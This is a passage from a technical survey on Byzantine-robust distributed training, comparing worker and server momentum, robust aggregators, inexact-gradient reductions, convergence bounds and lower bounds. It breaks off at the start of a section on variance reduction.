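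They also compared momentum with DynaBRO on MNIST, giving each method the same total number of gradients. Eight of the 17 workers were Byzantine and flipped the signs of their gradients, and a new random set of workers became Byzantine every K rounds. The server used the trimmed mean. Momentum with β = 0.99, which averages over roughly the last 100 gradients, failed at K = 100. With β = 0.9, which averages over about ten, it still worked well at K = 20. DynaBRO, without its filter, was stable for every K from 5 upwards.

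On CIFAR-10, with 25 workers that became Byzantine at random for limited periods, momentum with β = 0.9 did slightly better than DynaBRO when few workers were Byzantine at once. DynaBRO did much better in the two settings with more Byzantine workers, where they were sometimes the majority. A high β gives momentum a long memory, which helps against an attacker who keeps the same workers but hurts when the attacker can switch them, so the best β depends on how long a worker is likely to stay Byzantine.

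## Equivalence proofs: where momentum is computed and what robust aggregation amounts to

Only momentum that the workers compute, before aggregation, keeps the record of each worker's past gradients that helps against gradient noise. In ordinary distributed training, the model is exactly the same whether the workers or the server compute momentum.

### When the two kinds of momentum coincide

El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning*, compare the two arrangements. They leave out the factor (1 − β), so a gradient from k rounds ago has weight βᵏ. In round t, the server moves the model along one of these vectors:

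- server momentum: F(g₁(t), …, gₙ(t)) + β F(g₁(t−1), …, gₙ(t−1)) + β² F(g₁(t−2), …, gₙ(t−2)) + …
- worker momentum: F(g₁(t) + β g₁(t−1) + …, …, gₙ(t) + β gₙ(t−1) + …)

Suppose F is linear, meaning that it adds up the messages with fixed weights, as the average does with weights of 1/n. Then worker i's gradient from k rounds ago has the same coefficient in both expressions, namely that worker's weight times βᵏ. In the first round there are no past gradients, so both methods take the same step. The workers therefore compute their next gradients at the same model, so the second steps agree too, and so on for the whole run. Any guarantee for either arrangement therefore holds for the other.

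In practice, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues note, momentum usually runs on the server. The workers then have no running sums to store.

With the median, the result depends on where momentum is computed. Suppose three honest workers send 0, 1 and 5 in the first round and 5, 1 and 0 in the second, with β = 0.5.

| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, round 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
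| Gradients, round 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Server momentum after round 2 | – | – | – | 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| Worker momentum after round 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

Averaging gives 3 wherever momentum is computed, but the median gives 1.5 with server momentum and 2.5 with worker momentum. With server momentum, the median is 1 in both rounds because the 5 is never the middle value, so the server combines two 1s. With worker momentum, the third worker's second-round message still contains half of its earlier 5, and that message is the middle one.

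*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* keeps the factor (1 − β), which would halve all four results in the last two rows without closing the gap. A larger step size compensates exactly for this factor with the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, but not with centred clipping at a fixed τ, which shortens long messages more than short ones.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues observe that no existing robust rule is linear. In fact, no robust rule can be linear, and the two kinds of momentum differ for every robust rule. To prove this, suppose F satisfies the κ inequality with f ≥ 1 and the two kinds of momentum are always equal.

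1. Agreement over two rounds means that F(new + β·old) = F(new) + β·F(old) for any two sets of messages.
2. If all the new messages are zero, this becomes F(β·old) = β·F(old), because a robust rule returns 0 when every worker sends 0. Together, the two equations mean that F of a sum of two sets of messages is the sum of the two outputs.
3. If one worker sends v and all the others send 0, F must return 0, because the honest workers may all be among those that sent 0.
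4. Any set of messages is a sum of n sets in which only one worker sends something other than 0. F would therefore always return 0. But if every worker sends 1, a robust rule must return 1.

The assumption is therefore false, and for any robust rule there are messages on which the two kinds of momentum disagree.

### Why the placement is a security decision

A single-round guarantee bounds the aggregator's error by κ times the spread of the honest messages. Server momentum does not change that spread, because it smooths only the aggregator's output. This smoothing partly cancels random errors over time but does not reduce a bias that recurs in every round. Worker momentum smooths the messages before aggregation, so it changes the vectors the aggregator receives.

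The skewed data on which the median fails without an attacker illustrate this. With many workers, the median of the raw gradients is close to x − 1.26 in every round, although the true gradient is x − 1.5. A running average of these medians has the same bias, so training with server momentum still settles near 1.26. With worker momentum and a high β, each worker's running average is close to x − 1.5, so their median is too.

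Moving momentum from the workers to the server, perhaps to save memory on phones, therefore weakens the defence even if the aggregator is unchanged. Malinovsky and colleagues keep momentum on the workers for this reason, although their method does its other processing on the server.

Worker momentum can also do harm, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues call it a "double-edged sword". Suppose β = 0.9, a worker's true gradient was 1 in the first round, and its noise has standard deviation σ. If the true gradient is 1 again in the second round, the worker's message has a mean of 1.9 and noise of about 1.35σ, so the relative noise has fallen. But if the model has overshot a minimum and the true gradient is now −1, the mean is −0.1 and the noise is still 1.35σ. Relative to the mean, the noise is then about 13 times as large as in the raw gradient. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest switching to server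 momentum during such periods, or lowering β where the loss curves sharply. A smaller step size also helps, because the gradient then changes more slowly.

### A robust aggregator as an inexact gradient

Convergence proofs for Byzantine training usually take a proof for ordinary training and add the attacker's effect at each step. This becomes laborious for complicated methods. Gaucher and colleagues found a way to reuse existing theorems instead. They show that a robust aggregator is a special case of an inexact gradient oracle, which is any procedure that, given x, returns a vector ĝ(x) with

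‖ĝ(x) − ∇L(x)‖² ≤ ζ² + α ‖∇L(x)‖²

The absolute error ζ² remains even at the minimum. The relative error, with coefficient α, shrinks along with the gradient.

Suppose the honest workers send exact gradients that satisfy the heterogeneity condition with constants G and B, and F satisfies the κ inequality. The output of F is then an inexact gradient with ζ² = κG² and α = κB². The proof is one line:

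‖F(g₁, …, gₙ) − ∇L(x)‖² ≤ κ · (average over honest i of ‖∇Lᵢ(x) − ∇L(x)‖²) ≤ κG² + κB² ‖∇L(x)‖²

The first step applies the κ inequality to the honest workers, whose mean message is ∇L(x). The second multiplies the heterogeneity condition by κ. Both steps hold whatever the Byzantine workers send. An oracle theorem is therefore usable here only if it allows any error within the bound, including an error an attacker chose to do the most damage. This rules out theorems that rely on errors cancelling on average.

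For example, the Huber-type rule has a κ of 0.29 when two of 20 workers are Byzantine. If G = 1 and B² = 2, the absolute error is 0.29 and the relative coefficient is 0.57. If the true gradient has length 10, the error has length at most 7.6, so the output still points in broadly the right direction. If the true gradient has length 0.5, the error may have length 0.65, which is enough to reverse the output's direction.

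### Gradient descent comes within a constant of the limit

Let M be the greatest curvature of the honest loss L. If the step size γ is at most 1/M, a step along ĝ(x) changes the loss by at most

(γ/2) · ( ‖ĝ(x) − ∇L(x)‖² − ‖∇L(x)‖² )

The loss therefore falls as long as the error is shorter than the true gradient. The error bound above guarantees this while ‖∇L(x)‖² > κG²/(1 − κB²), provided that κB² < 1. In the example, the loss is guaranteed to fall until the gradient's length has dropped to 0.82.

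For a loss whose curvature is at least μ everywhere, Gaucher and colleagues take a 2020 theorem by Ajalloeian and Stich on biased gradients and substitute the two errors. After T rounds, with L* the lowest possible loss, this gives

L(x(T)) − L* ≤ (1 − γμ(1 − κB²))ᵀ · (L(x(0)) − L*) + κG² / (μ(1 − κB²))

The first term tends to zero and the second is the error floor. The matching impossibility result is that no algorithm can guarantee an excess loss below

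(G²/(8μ)) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f)

With the lowest possible coefficient, κ = f/(n − 2f), the floor in the corollary is exactly eight times this limit. Summing the one-step inequality directly halves the floor and reduces the factor to four, the same as for the squared gradient. The factor is larger for rules that people can run in practice. In the example with the Huber-type rule, it is 32, because the corollary's floor is 0.67 G²/μ and the limit is 0.021 G²/μ.

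### Faster methods and the attackers they tolerate

The oracle view separates the server step from the aggregator, so the server can use any method for which a suitable oracle theorem exists. The workers still send plain gradients. The main benefit is fewer rounds, each of which requires communication with every worker.

Gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to the condition number q = M/μ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. Accelerated methods, such as Nesterov's momentum, need only about √q. Both figures are multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the desired accuracy.

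Errors in the gradient threaten this gain in two ways. An absolute error seemed for years to leave accelerated methods with a floor √q times higher than that of gradient descent. Gaucher and colleagues credit a 2021 paper by Jambulapati and colleagues with showing that this is avoidable. Relative error has proved harder to handle. Kornilov, Alkousa and colleagues (2023), in *Intermediate Gradient Methods with Relative Inexactness*, study accelerated methods whose gradients have only relative error, and their analysis allows an α of order 1/q. Gaucher and colleagues raise this to 1/√q and allow absolute error as well, with a floor of the same order as that of gradient descent. Their method keeps two models, x and z, and repeats three steps:

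1. Mix the two models: y = τx + (1 − τ)z.
2. Obtain an aggregated gradient at y and take a step from there: z ← y − θ ĝ(y).
3. Obtain a second aggregated gradient, at the new z, and move the other model: x ← x + ημ(z − x) − η ĝ(z).

The numbers τ, θ and η are fixed in advance.

Their other approach requires the server to have a proxy for the honest loss, such as the loss on a small dataset of its own or on the data of a worker it trusts. In each round the server obtains one aggregated gradient, uses it to correct the proxy's slope at the current model, and minimises the corrected proxy without further communication. The number of rounds depends on Δ/μ instead of q, where Δ measures how much the curvature of the proxy differs from that of the honest loss. If all workers draw m examples from the same distribution, Δ/μ is smaller than q by a factor of up to about √m. But most of the literature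 assumes that the server has neither trusted data nor a trusted worker.

The next table compares the methods for q = 100, Δ = 10μ and the worst-case heterogeneity, where B² is about 200. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so the figures show only orders of magnitude.

| Server step | Rounds | In this case | Byzantine fraction tolerated | In this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | q | 100 | 1/q | 1% |
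| Accelerated, Kornilov and colleagues | √q | 10 | 1/q² | 0.01% |
| Accelerated, Gaucher and colleagues | √q | 10 | 1/q^1.5 | 0.1% |
| Proxy loss | Δ/μ | 10 | (μ/Δ)² | 1% |
| Proxy loss, accelerated | √(Δ/μ) | 3 | 1/q² | 0.01% |

A tenfold reduction in rounds through acceleration lowers the guaranteed tolerance from about one worker in 100 to one in 1,000. The proxy method gives the same reduction in rounds without lowering the tolerance. Real data are often less heterogeneous than the worst case. If B² is 2, the condition for acceleration at q = 100 is roughly κ < 0.05, which an ideal aggregator would meet with up to about 4.5 per cent Byzantine workers.

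Gaucher and colleagues tested the methods on MNIST with a simple classifier, 40 honest workers, the Huber-type rule and a version of the A Little Is Enough attack tuned to do the most damage. With mildly different data across workers and no attacker, gradient descent needed 2,414 rounds to reduce the excess loss to 0.01 per cent of its starting value. The accelerated method needed 367 and the proxy method 31. With one Byzantine worker added, all three stalled at 1.6 per cent, after 339, 171 and 10 rounds respectively. The speedup from acceleration fell from a factor of 6.6 to 2 because the methods reached this error floor before gradient descent had fallen far behind.

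With more heterogeneous data and five Byzantine workers among 45, both accelerated methods ended with a higher loss than they started with. Gradient descent and the proxy method removed only 11 to 13 per cent of the excess loss. This fits the prediction that acceleration breaks down first, although no method worked well in that setting.

All the guarantees for faster methods assume strongly convex losses, which neural networks do not have. For other smooth losses, the oracle view still gives the bound on the gradient that plain gradient descent reaches.

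### New oracle theorems carry over, but lower bounds do not

Because the reduction is short, later work on inexact gradients applies to Byzantine training even if it doesn't consider attackers. *Adaptive First-Order Methods with Composite Gradient Error* (Vasin, Tyurin and Gasnikov, 2026) analyses an accelerated method with both kinds of error. In the terms used here, the method needs on the order of √q or 9κB²q rounds, whichever is larger, as long as κB² is at most 1/9. It therefore slows down gradually as the attacker gains strength. Only the version with known constants carries over directly, because the version that adapts to an unknown curvature compares exact loss values, and a server that gets those values from its workers cannot trust them.

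Tyurin, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *LongTails*, had AI agents search for better bounds in optimisation and checked the proofs by computer. One of the theorems covers gradients with both kinds of error. As Vasin and colleagues restate it, it holds for every relative error below 1, which here means every κB² below 1, the same range as for gradient descent. With q = 10,000 and κB² = 0.001, it gives a bound of about 1,140 rounds times a logarithmic factor, compared with about 10,000 for gradient descent. With q = 100 and κB² = 0.05, its constants are too large for it to improve on gradient descent.

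It is still unknown how much relative error accelerated methods can tolerate. Vasin and Gasnikov (2026), in *Applying Potential Theory to Lower Bounds for Gradient Methods*, prove that if κB² stays at 0.25 while q grows, there is an inexact oracle with which every method of the usual kind needs at least on the order of q^0.6 rounds. That rules out √q rounds, but the best known methods need on the order of q. More generally, acceleration is possible while √(κB²) is at most of order q^(−1/4) and impossible in the worst case if it shrinks more slowly than 1/ln q, but the range in between is open.

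This lower bound does not show that Byzantine workers can prevent acceleration, because the reduction holds in only one direction. Every Byzantine system that meets the conditions provides an inexact gradient, so any guarantee a method has for all inexact gradients also holds for that system. But an inexact oracle may make errors that no attacker can cause. For the honest messages 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, the κ bound allows the trimmed mean an error of 0.42, but a single Byzantine worker cannot cause an error larger than about 0.13.

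Vasin and Gasnikov found a mistake of this kind in their own earlier preprint, which had applied a lower bound for a broad class of oracles to a narrower class. The limit on the error floor avoids this problem because its proof deals with Byzantine workers directly. The link between gradient attacks and data poisoning likewise holds in both directions only under certain conditions, such as that the attack converges.

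### Noisy gradients and the identity of workers

The reduction assumes exact gradients. If each honest gradient has noise of variance σ², the expected spread of the honest messages grows by up to σ², and the aggregator's squared error can grow by about κσ². The oracle view can accommodate larger batches, because they only reduce σ², but not worker momentum.

Each call to the oracle returns a single vector. If the aggregator has no memory and ignores who sent which message, a server that works only with these vectors cannot recover the senders' identities. The method as a whole therefore remains permutation-invariant, even if the server applies momentum, acceleration or a proxy loss. The impossibility proof of Karimireddy and colleagues then applies, and an error of order (f/n)σ²/μ remains on some problems. Removing this error at a fixed batch size requires tracking each worker over time,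 and Gaucher and colleagues acknowledge that their reduction does not cover worker momentum.

The κ inequality still holds when the messages are running averages, but it bounds the distance from the aggregator's output to the honest workers' mean momentum. This mean combines gradients from earlier models and generally differs from ∇L(x). A convergence proof for worker momentum therefore also has to bound the distance between the mean momentum and ∇L(x), and track both distances from round to round.

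## Convergence proofs: what worker momentum adds

Worker momentum brings honest workers' messages closer together but also makes them out of date. A convergence proof has to show that the first effect outweighs the second over a whole training run. The first such theorem, from 2021, covers honest workers with identical data. By 2026 the theory also covered honest workers whose data differ, with lower bounds of the same order as the upper bounds.

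### How momentum separates noise from bias

If the true gradient stayed constant, an honest worker's messages would vary only because of noise. Write v(t) for the variance of the noise in the message of round t. The update m(t) = β m(t−1) + (1 − β) g(t) multiplies the old noise by β and the new noise by 1 − β. Multiplying a random error by β multiplies its variance by β², and the variances of independent errors add up, so

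v(t) = β² v(t−1) + (1 − β)² σ²

The variance stops changing when v(t) = v(t−1), which happens at

v = σ² (1 − β)² / (1 − β²) = σ² (1 − β)/(1 + β)

A steady bias does not shrink in this way. If a worker adds the same amount b to every gradient, its running average settles at a bias of βb + (1 − β)b = b for any β.

| β | Standard deviation of the noise | A bias of σ, in standard deviations | Equivalent number of averaged gradients |
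|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.23σ | 4.4 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.071σ | 14 | 199 |

A Little Is Enough relies on the fact that, without momentum, a false message one standard deviation from the mean looks like an honest one. With β = 0.9, the same message is more than four standard deviations from the mean. Karimireddy and colleagues estimate the effect more roughly, reasoning that momentum averages about 1/(1 − β) past gradients and so multiplies the honest variance by 1 − β. For β close to 1, the exact variance is about half their estimate.

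The attacker can shrink its bias to 0.23σ so that its message looks ordinary again. But a steady bias b causes an excess loss of b²/(2μ), where μ is the curvature of the loss, so the smaller bias causes only a nineteenth as much excess loss.

### The cost of old gradients

The gradients in a worker's running average have an average age of β/(1 − β) rounds, which is 9 at β = 0.9 and 99 at β = 0.99. The model has moved since the worker computed them. If M is the greatest curvature of the honest loss, a step of length γ‖∇L‖ changes the gradient by at most γM‖∇L‖. Over the average age, the error from old gradients therefore comes to roughly

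γM · β/(1 − β) · ‖∇L‖

This is small compared with the gradient only if 1 − β is several times larger than γM, so the convergence proofs tie β to the step size. Karimireddy and colleagues set 1 − β to 8γM, which gives β = 0.992 when γM = 0.001.

Ignoring the condition can make training unstable even without noise or attackers. Suppose the loss is x²/2, for which M = 1, and training starts at x = 1 with γ = 0.1. Plain gradient descent approaches the minimum at 0 without crossing it. With β = 0.99, old gradients keep pushing the model past the minimum, and x reaches about −0.6 after about 100 rounds before it turns back. If γ is reduced to 0.00125, so that 1 − β = 8γM, the model does not cross the minimum. A defender who raises β to reduce noise in the messages must therefore also take smaller steps, which means training for more rounds.

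With m(0) = 0 and β = 0.99, a worker's first message is only a hundredth of its gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues avoid this by using β = 0 in the first round.

### The ratio of noise to gradient

*Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2021) is the revised conference version of the 2020 paper on worker and server momentum. It studies the variance-norm ratio, the variance of an honest message divided by the squared length of its mean. Early guarantees, such as the one for Krum, require this ratio to be small.

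Their momentum leaves out the factor 1 − β, so it increases the variance, by a factor of 5.3 at β = 0.9. But if the true gradient stays the same, the squared length of the mean message grows by a factor of 100, so the ratio of variance to squared length falls to a nineteenth of its value without momentum.

In general, the result depends on how the gradient changes along the way. Write ∇L(u) for the true gradient in round u. The ratio in round t is

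Σ β^(2(t−u)) σ² / Σ β^(2(t−u)) (‖∇L(u)‖² + s(u))

where both sums run over all rounds u up to t, and

s(u) = 2 · Σ_{v<u} β^(u−v) ⟨∇L(u), ∇L(v)⟩

El Mhamdi and colleagues call s(u) the straightness of the path. It is positive if the current gradient points broadly the same way as the earlier ones, and negative if it points against them. The next table shows three cases after many rounds, with β = 0.9 and gradients of equal length.

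| Path of the true gradient | s(u), as a multiple of ‖∇L(u)‖² | Effect on the variance-norm ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction every round | 18 | Divided by 19 |
| At right angles to all earlier gradients | 0 | Unchanged |
| Reversed every round | −0.95 | Multiplied by 19 |

In the last case, the model jumps back and forth across a narrow valley of the loss in every round. This is an extreme form of the overshooting that makes worker momentum harmful.

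For Krum with n = 20 and f = 4, the original guarantee requires noise below about a tenth of the gradient's length. Raw gradients with noise of 0.4 times that length don't meet this condition. On a straight path, momentum with β = 0.9 meets it by reducing the noise to 0.09 times the length of the mean message.

This analysis explains when momentum should help but does not prove that training converges. At any fixed β, the ratio still becomes too large close to a minimum. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore describe the benefit shown in this work as an empirical observation without a guarantee.

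### The first convergence theorem

Karimireddy and colleagues proved a guarantee for the whole run. They assume that all honest workers draw from the same data, that the noise variance is at most σ², and that the same workers stay Byzantine throughout. The aggregator must meet their 2021 definition of robustness, with some constant c. With a step size proportional to 1/√T over T rounds, the average squared gradient is then at most of order

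√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + f/n) )

The bound tends to zero as T grows. The memory in each worker's momentum lets the method avoid the error floor of order (f/n)σ²/μ that applies to every permutation-invariant method. Because 1 − β is proportional to the step size, which is smaller for larger T, a longer run uses a higher β. If β = 0.99 suits a run of 10,000 rounds, the theorem gives 0.999 for a million rounds. The honest messages are therefore less noisy in longer runs, so the attacker can hide only a smaller bias among them.

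Byzantine workers still slow training down. Up to constants, the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy is proportional to 1/n without an attacker and to (1 + f)/n with f Byzantine workers. By this scaling, training takes five times as long with four Byzantine workers. As in estimating an honest mean, adding workers helps little if the Byzantine fraction stays the same. Karimireddy and colleagues advise smaller steps and a higher β as the Byzantine fraction rises.

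The theorem applies to any aggregator that meets the definition, but centred clipping is the only one that the 2021 paper proves meets it. The result is therefore limited to a Byzantine fraction of at most 10 per cent and requires a threshold τ that depends on the noise level and, with momentum, on β.

The constants are also too large to guide practice. For centred clipping, c is 4,000. With 20 workers, two of them Byzantine (f = 2), the full bound contains the factor 1 + cf = 8,001 instead of 1 + f = 3. Taken literally, the bound implies that training would need at least 8,001 times as many rounds as without an attacker. The theorem proves that the error eventually disappears, but does not show that this happens within a practical number of rounds.

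The definition also requires the honest messages to be independent, but running averages from different workers are not strictly independent, because the workers compute their gradients at shared models that everyone's earlier messages influenced. A definition that holds for any set of vectors avoids this problem.

### Any resilient rule, with up to half the workers Byzantine

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* uses such a definition. Its framework, RESAM, combines worker momentum with any (f, λ)-resilient aggregator, meaning one whose error is at most λ times the largest distance between two honest messages. The trimmed mean, both medians, minimum-diameter averaging and the modified Krum all qualify for every f below n/2.

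The theorem again assumes that all honest workers draw from the same data, and it sets β = √(1 − 24γM). The output x̂ is a random choice among the models the server passed through. For a suitable step size proportional to 1/√T and a large enough T, the expected squared gradient at x̂ is at most

2 · √( (6912 λ²(n − f) + 288/(n − f)) · M a₀ σ²/T )

plus a term that shrinks faster, of order 1/T^(3/2). The constant a₀ depends only on the starting point: it is eight times the initial excess loss plus ‖∇L(x(1))‖²/(2M). The guaranteed squared gradient can be made as small as desired by training longer, and halving it takes four times as many rounds.

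The proof tracks two distances that any proof for worker momentum has to bound. The aggregator's error e is the distance from the aggregator's output to the honest workers' mean momentum, and the lag r is the distance from that mean momentum to the current true gradient.

The error is small because the honest running averages draw together. Let dᵢ(t) be the difference between worker i's momentum and the honest mean, and let ḡ(t) be the mean of the honest gradients. Then

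dᵢ(t) = β dᵢ(t−1) + (1 − β)(gᵢ(t) − ḡ(t))

All honest workers have the same true gradient, so it cancels in gᵢ(t) − ḡ(t) and only noise remains. The variance of these differences therefore shrinks, like that of the noise in a single message, to order σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β). At a fixed β it levels off there. The differences tend to zero only because the theorem uses a β closer to 1 for longer runs.

The lag works the other way, since a higher β leaves more old gradients in the average. In a round where the lag is large, the server may step in the wrong direction and the loss may rise. A proof that tracks the loss alone then fails, because the loss does not fall steadily. Farhadkhani and colleagues instead track a combination of the loss and the lag:

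V = 2L(x) + r²/(8M)

(The paper's main text has M² in place of M, but M agrees with the theorem's constants.) Such a combination is called a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases overall even when some of its parts do not. The table gives upper bounds on the expected change in each part of V in one round, to leading order for small γM.

| Source of the change | Effect on 2L(x) | Effect on r²/(8M) | Total |
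|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | −γ‖∇L‖² | +0.5γ‖∇L‖² | −0.5γ‖∇L‖² |
| Lag | +2γr² | −2.4γr² | −0.4γr² |
| Aggregator's error | +2γe² | +0.25γe² | +2.25γe² |
| New noise | – | +18γ²Mσ²/(n − f) | +18γ²Mσ²/(n − f) |

The row for the lag shows why the formula for β contains the number 24. A lag can raise the loss term by 2γr², but with this β the lag term falls by about 2.4γr² in the same round, so the total still decreases.

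Only the aggregator's error and the new noise can raise V. The error e² is proportional to 1 − β, which is proportional to γ, so 2.25γe² is of order γ², like the term for new noise. Summing over all T rounds and dividing by γT leaves one term of order 1/(γT) and another of order γσ². With γ proportional to 1/√T, both shrink as 1/√T. Without momentum, e² would be of order κσ² at every step size, so the same sum and division would leave a noise floor of order κσ² however long the run.

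The way RESAM's rates depend on the number of workers is less convincing. When few workers are Byzantine, the bound for Krum and the two medians gets worse as n grows. This is at least partly because the definition of resilient averaging bounds the aggregator's error by the distance between the two most extreme honest messages, though Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest the cause is that these rules select a middle value instead of averaging. With 100 workers and f = 4, the factor λ²(n − f) for Krum is about 390. In later bounds that use κ, the corresponding factor is 6.26, which does not grow with n.

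RESAM also guarantees only a small gradient, which can occur at a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some directions. Farhadkhani and colleagues left this problem and the case of workers that have different data to future work.

### Workers with different data

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues extended the theory to heterogeneous data with a constant bound G. Ruan and colleagues added the part B, which grows with the gradient, and analysed training with and without momentum under the same assumptions. They use the κ inequality, so their bounds depend on the honest spread, written S(t) here. With worker momentum, its expected value satisfies

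S(t) ≤ β S(t−1) + (1 − β)(G² + B²‖∇L‖²) + (1 − β)² σ²

The noise has a factor of (1 − β)² because errors from different rounds are independent. Heterogeneity has only a factor of 1 − β, because the same worker differs from the others in the same way round after round. If the gradient changes slowly, the bound settles at

S = G² + B²‖∇L‖² + (1 − β)σ²

With β = 0, the full σ² is present. As β approaches 1, the noise term disappears and the other two stay the same.

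The part B complicates the proof, because the spread of the messages now depends on how large the gradient was in earlier rounds. Ruan and colleagues therefore add the spread to the Lyapunov function as a third term, next to the loss and the lag. For losses that may have many local minima, and with a step size proportional to 1/√T, they obtain these results:

| Update rule | Part that shrinks as 1/√T | Error floor on the squared gradient |
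|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (Δ + σ²)/(1 − κB²) | κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²) |
| Worker momentum | (Δ + (1 + κ)σ²)/(1 − κB²) | κG²/(1 − κB²) |

Here Δ is the initial excess loss, and the table leaves out constant factors. Momentum removes σ² from the floor but does not improve the 1/√T rate.

If the loss also satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality with constant μ, the excess loss approaches its floor at the faster rate of 1/T. The floors in the table, divided by μ, then apply to the excess loss. To achieve this rate, the server keeps the step size constant for the first half of the run and then reduces it in proportion to 1/t, while the workers raise β as the step size falls.

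### Why the floors cannot be lower

Ruan and colleagues also proved that the floors have the right order, using an example with two honest workers, no Byzantine workers and one parameter. The aggregator in the proof is given the honest mean and returns a value as far from it as the κ inequality permits, always on the same side. A simplified version with κ = 0.25 shows the effect of each source of disagreement.

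To illustrate heterogeneity, suppose one worker has the loss x²/2 + x and the other has x²/2 − x, so that G = 1 and B = 0. Their gradients are x + 1 and x − 1, with mean x and a spread of 1. The aggregator's error can be as large as √0.25 = 0.5, so suppose it returns x − 0.5 in every round. Training then settles at x = 0.5, although the average loss is lowest at x = 0. The squared gradient of the average loss at x = 0.5 is 0.25, which equals κG². With worker momentum, the two running averages still end up 1 above and 1 below their mean, so the aggregator can make the same error and the model settles at the same point.

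To see the effect of noise, suppose both workers have the loss x²/2 and each gradient is too high or too low by 1, with equal probability. In half of the rounds both errors have the same sign, so the messages agree and the aggregator must return their common value. In the other half the messages differ, and the aggregator can be wrong by 0.5. Its average error is then 0.25, and with small steps the model settles around x = 0.25. Momentum with β = 0.99 brings the messages closer together, which reduces the average error to at most about 0.025.

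The factor 1 − κB² has a similar explanation. If the two gradients are (1 + B)x and (1 − B)x, the κ inequality allows the aggregator to return (1 − √κ·B)x. As κB² approaches 1, this output approaches zero for every x, so the model stops moving wherever it is.

These lower bounds apply to the class of all aggregators with a given κ. They show that the κ inequality alone cannot guarantee a better floor, but not that an attacker can push a particular rule, such as Krum or the trimmed mean, to that floor. With n = 100 and f = 4, for example, the theorem guarantees that some rule with the coefficient proved for Krum has a floor of order 6.26 G², but that rule need not be Krum. The separate bound that Allouah and colleagues proved for every algorithm is much lower in this case, about 0.01 G² when B = 0.

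### Constants and conditions in the 2026 bounds

The agreement between the upper and lower bounds also leaves out constants. For B = 0 and very small steps, the explicit upper bounds on the average squared gradient are approximately

- plain gradient: 2Δ/(γT) + 4γMσ²/(n − f) + κσ² + κG²
- worker momentum: 6Δ/(γT) + 432γMσ²/(n − f) + 2016κγMσ² + 56κG²

Momentum replaces κσ² with 2016κγMσ², which is smaller only if γM is below about 0.0005. The theorem sets β = 1 − 36γM, so the noise term in its guarantee is smaller than for plain gradients only when β is above about 0.98. The variance calculation at the start of this section shows a benefit at much lower values of β, so this threshold probably comes from the proof more than the method. The same is likely true of the factor of 56 in front of κG², since the floor in the two-worker example was κG² with and without momentum.

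A more serious gap is that the momentum proof allows much less heterogeneity than the proof for plain gradients. With plain gradients and small steps, κB² may be almost 1. With momentum it must be below 1/56, or below 1/28 with a constant step size and a different choice of β. If B² = 2, the 1/56 condition requires κ to be below 0.009. Even an ideal aggregator would meet it only if fewer than about 0.9 per cent of the workers were Byzantine, compared with 25 per cent for plain gradients. The lower bounds do not show that momentum fails between these two limits, so a better proof might close the gap.

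All these theorems also assume a fixed limit M on the curvature. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) lets the curvature grow with the gradient, and Malinovsky and colleagues extend the analysis to other ways of measuring step length.

### How the work divides between momentum and the aggregator

The two floors show which part of the error each defence controls. The next table gives their values for n = 100, f = 4 and B = 0, without constant factors, using the upper bounds on κ from the single-round proofs.

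| Aggregator | Noisy gradients (σ² = 10, G² = 1): plain | With momentum | Different data (σ² = 1, G² = 10): plain | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 69 | 6.3 | 69 | 63 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.0 | 0.27 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Lowest possible κ | 0.48 | 0.043 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Whichever aggregator the server uses, momentum divides the guaranteed floor by 11 when noise causes most of the disagreement between workers, but by only 1.1 when differences in their data cause most of it. Replacing Krum with the trimmed mean divides the floor by 23 in both cases. An operator whose workers hold very different data therefore gains little from momentum and has to reduce κ or make the data more alike.

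In practice, β is usually fixed, so some of the noise part remains. At β = 0.9, a nineteenth of it remains. For the trimmed mean with noisy gradients, this gives a floor of about 0.42, compared with 0.27 in the limit as β approaches 1. Raising β to 0.99 lowers the floor to about 0.29.

When all workers have the same data, G and B are zero and worker momentum removes the floor entirely, whichever aggregator the server uses. The aggregator then affects only how long training takes. Ruan and colleagues' explicit bound on the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/(n − f) + 4.7κ. With 100 workers and f = 4, this bound is about 23 times as large for Krum as for the trimmed mean.

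## Other update rules: variance reduction, normalised steps and history-based filters

Worker momentum brings honest workers' messages closer together by averaging each worker's past gradients. In variance reduction, a worker instead uses old gradients to cancel the noise in a new one. This has faster proven convergence than momentum but needs extra computation or memory. The server can also use the past, by adding up each worker's messages over time to see who drifts away from the rest. None of the alternatives to momentum removes the error floor due to heterogeneity.

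### Cancelling noise with stored gradients

Suppose a worker holds three examples with the losses (x − y)²/2 for y = 0, 1 and 5. At x = 1 it computes and stores their gradients, 1, 0 and −4, with mean −1. The model then moves to 1.1, where the worker's true gradient is −0.9. A fresh gradient from one random example would be 1.1, 0.1 or −3.9. SAGA, a variance-reduction method from 2014, corrects it:

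message = new gradient of the drawn example − its stored gradient + mean of all stored gradients

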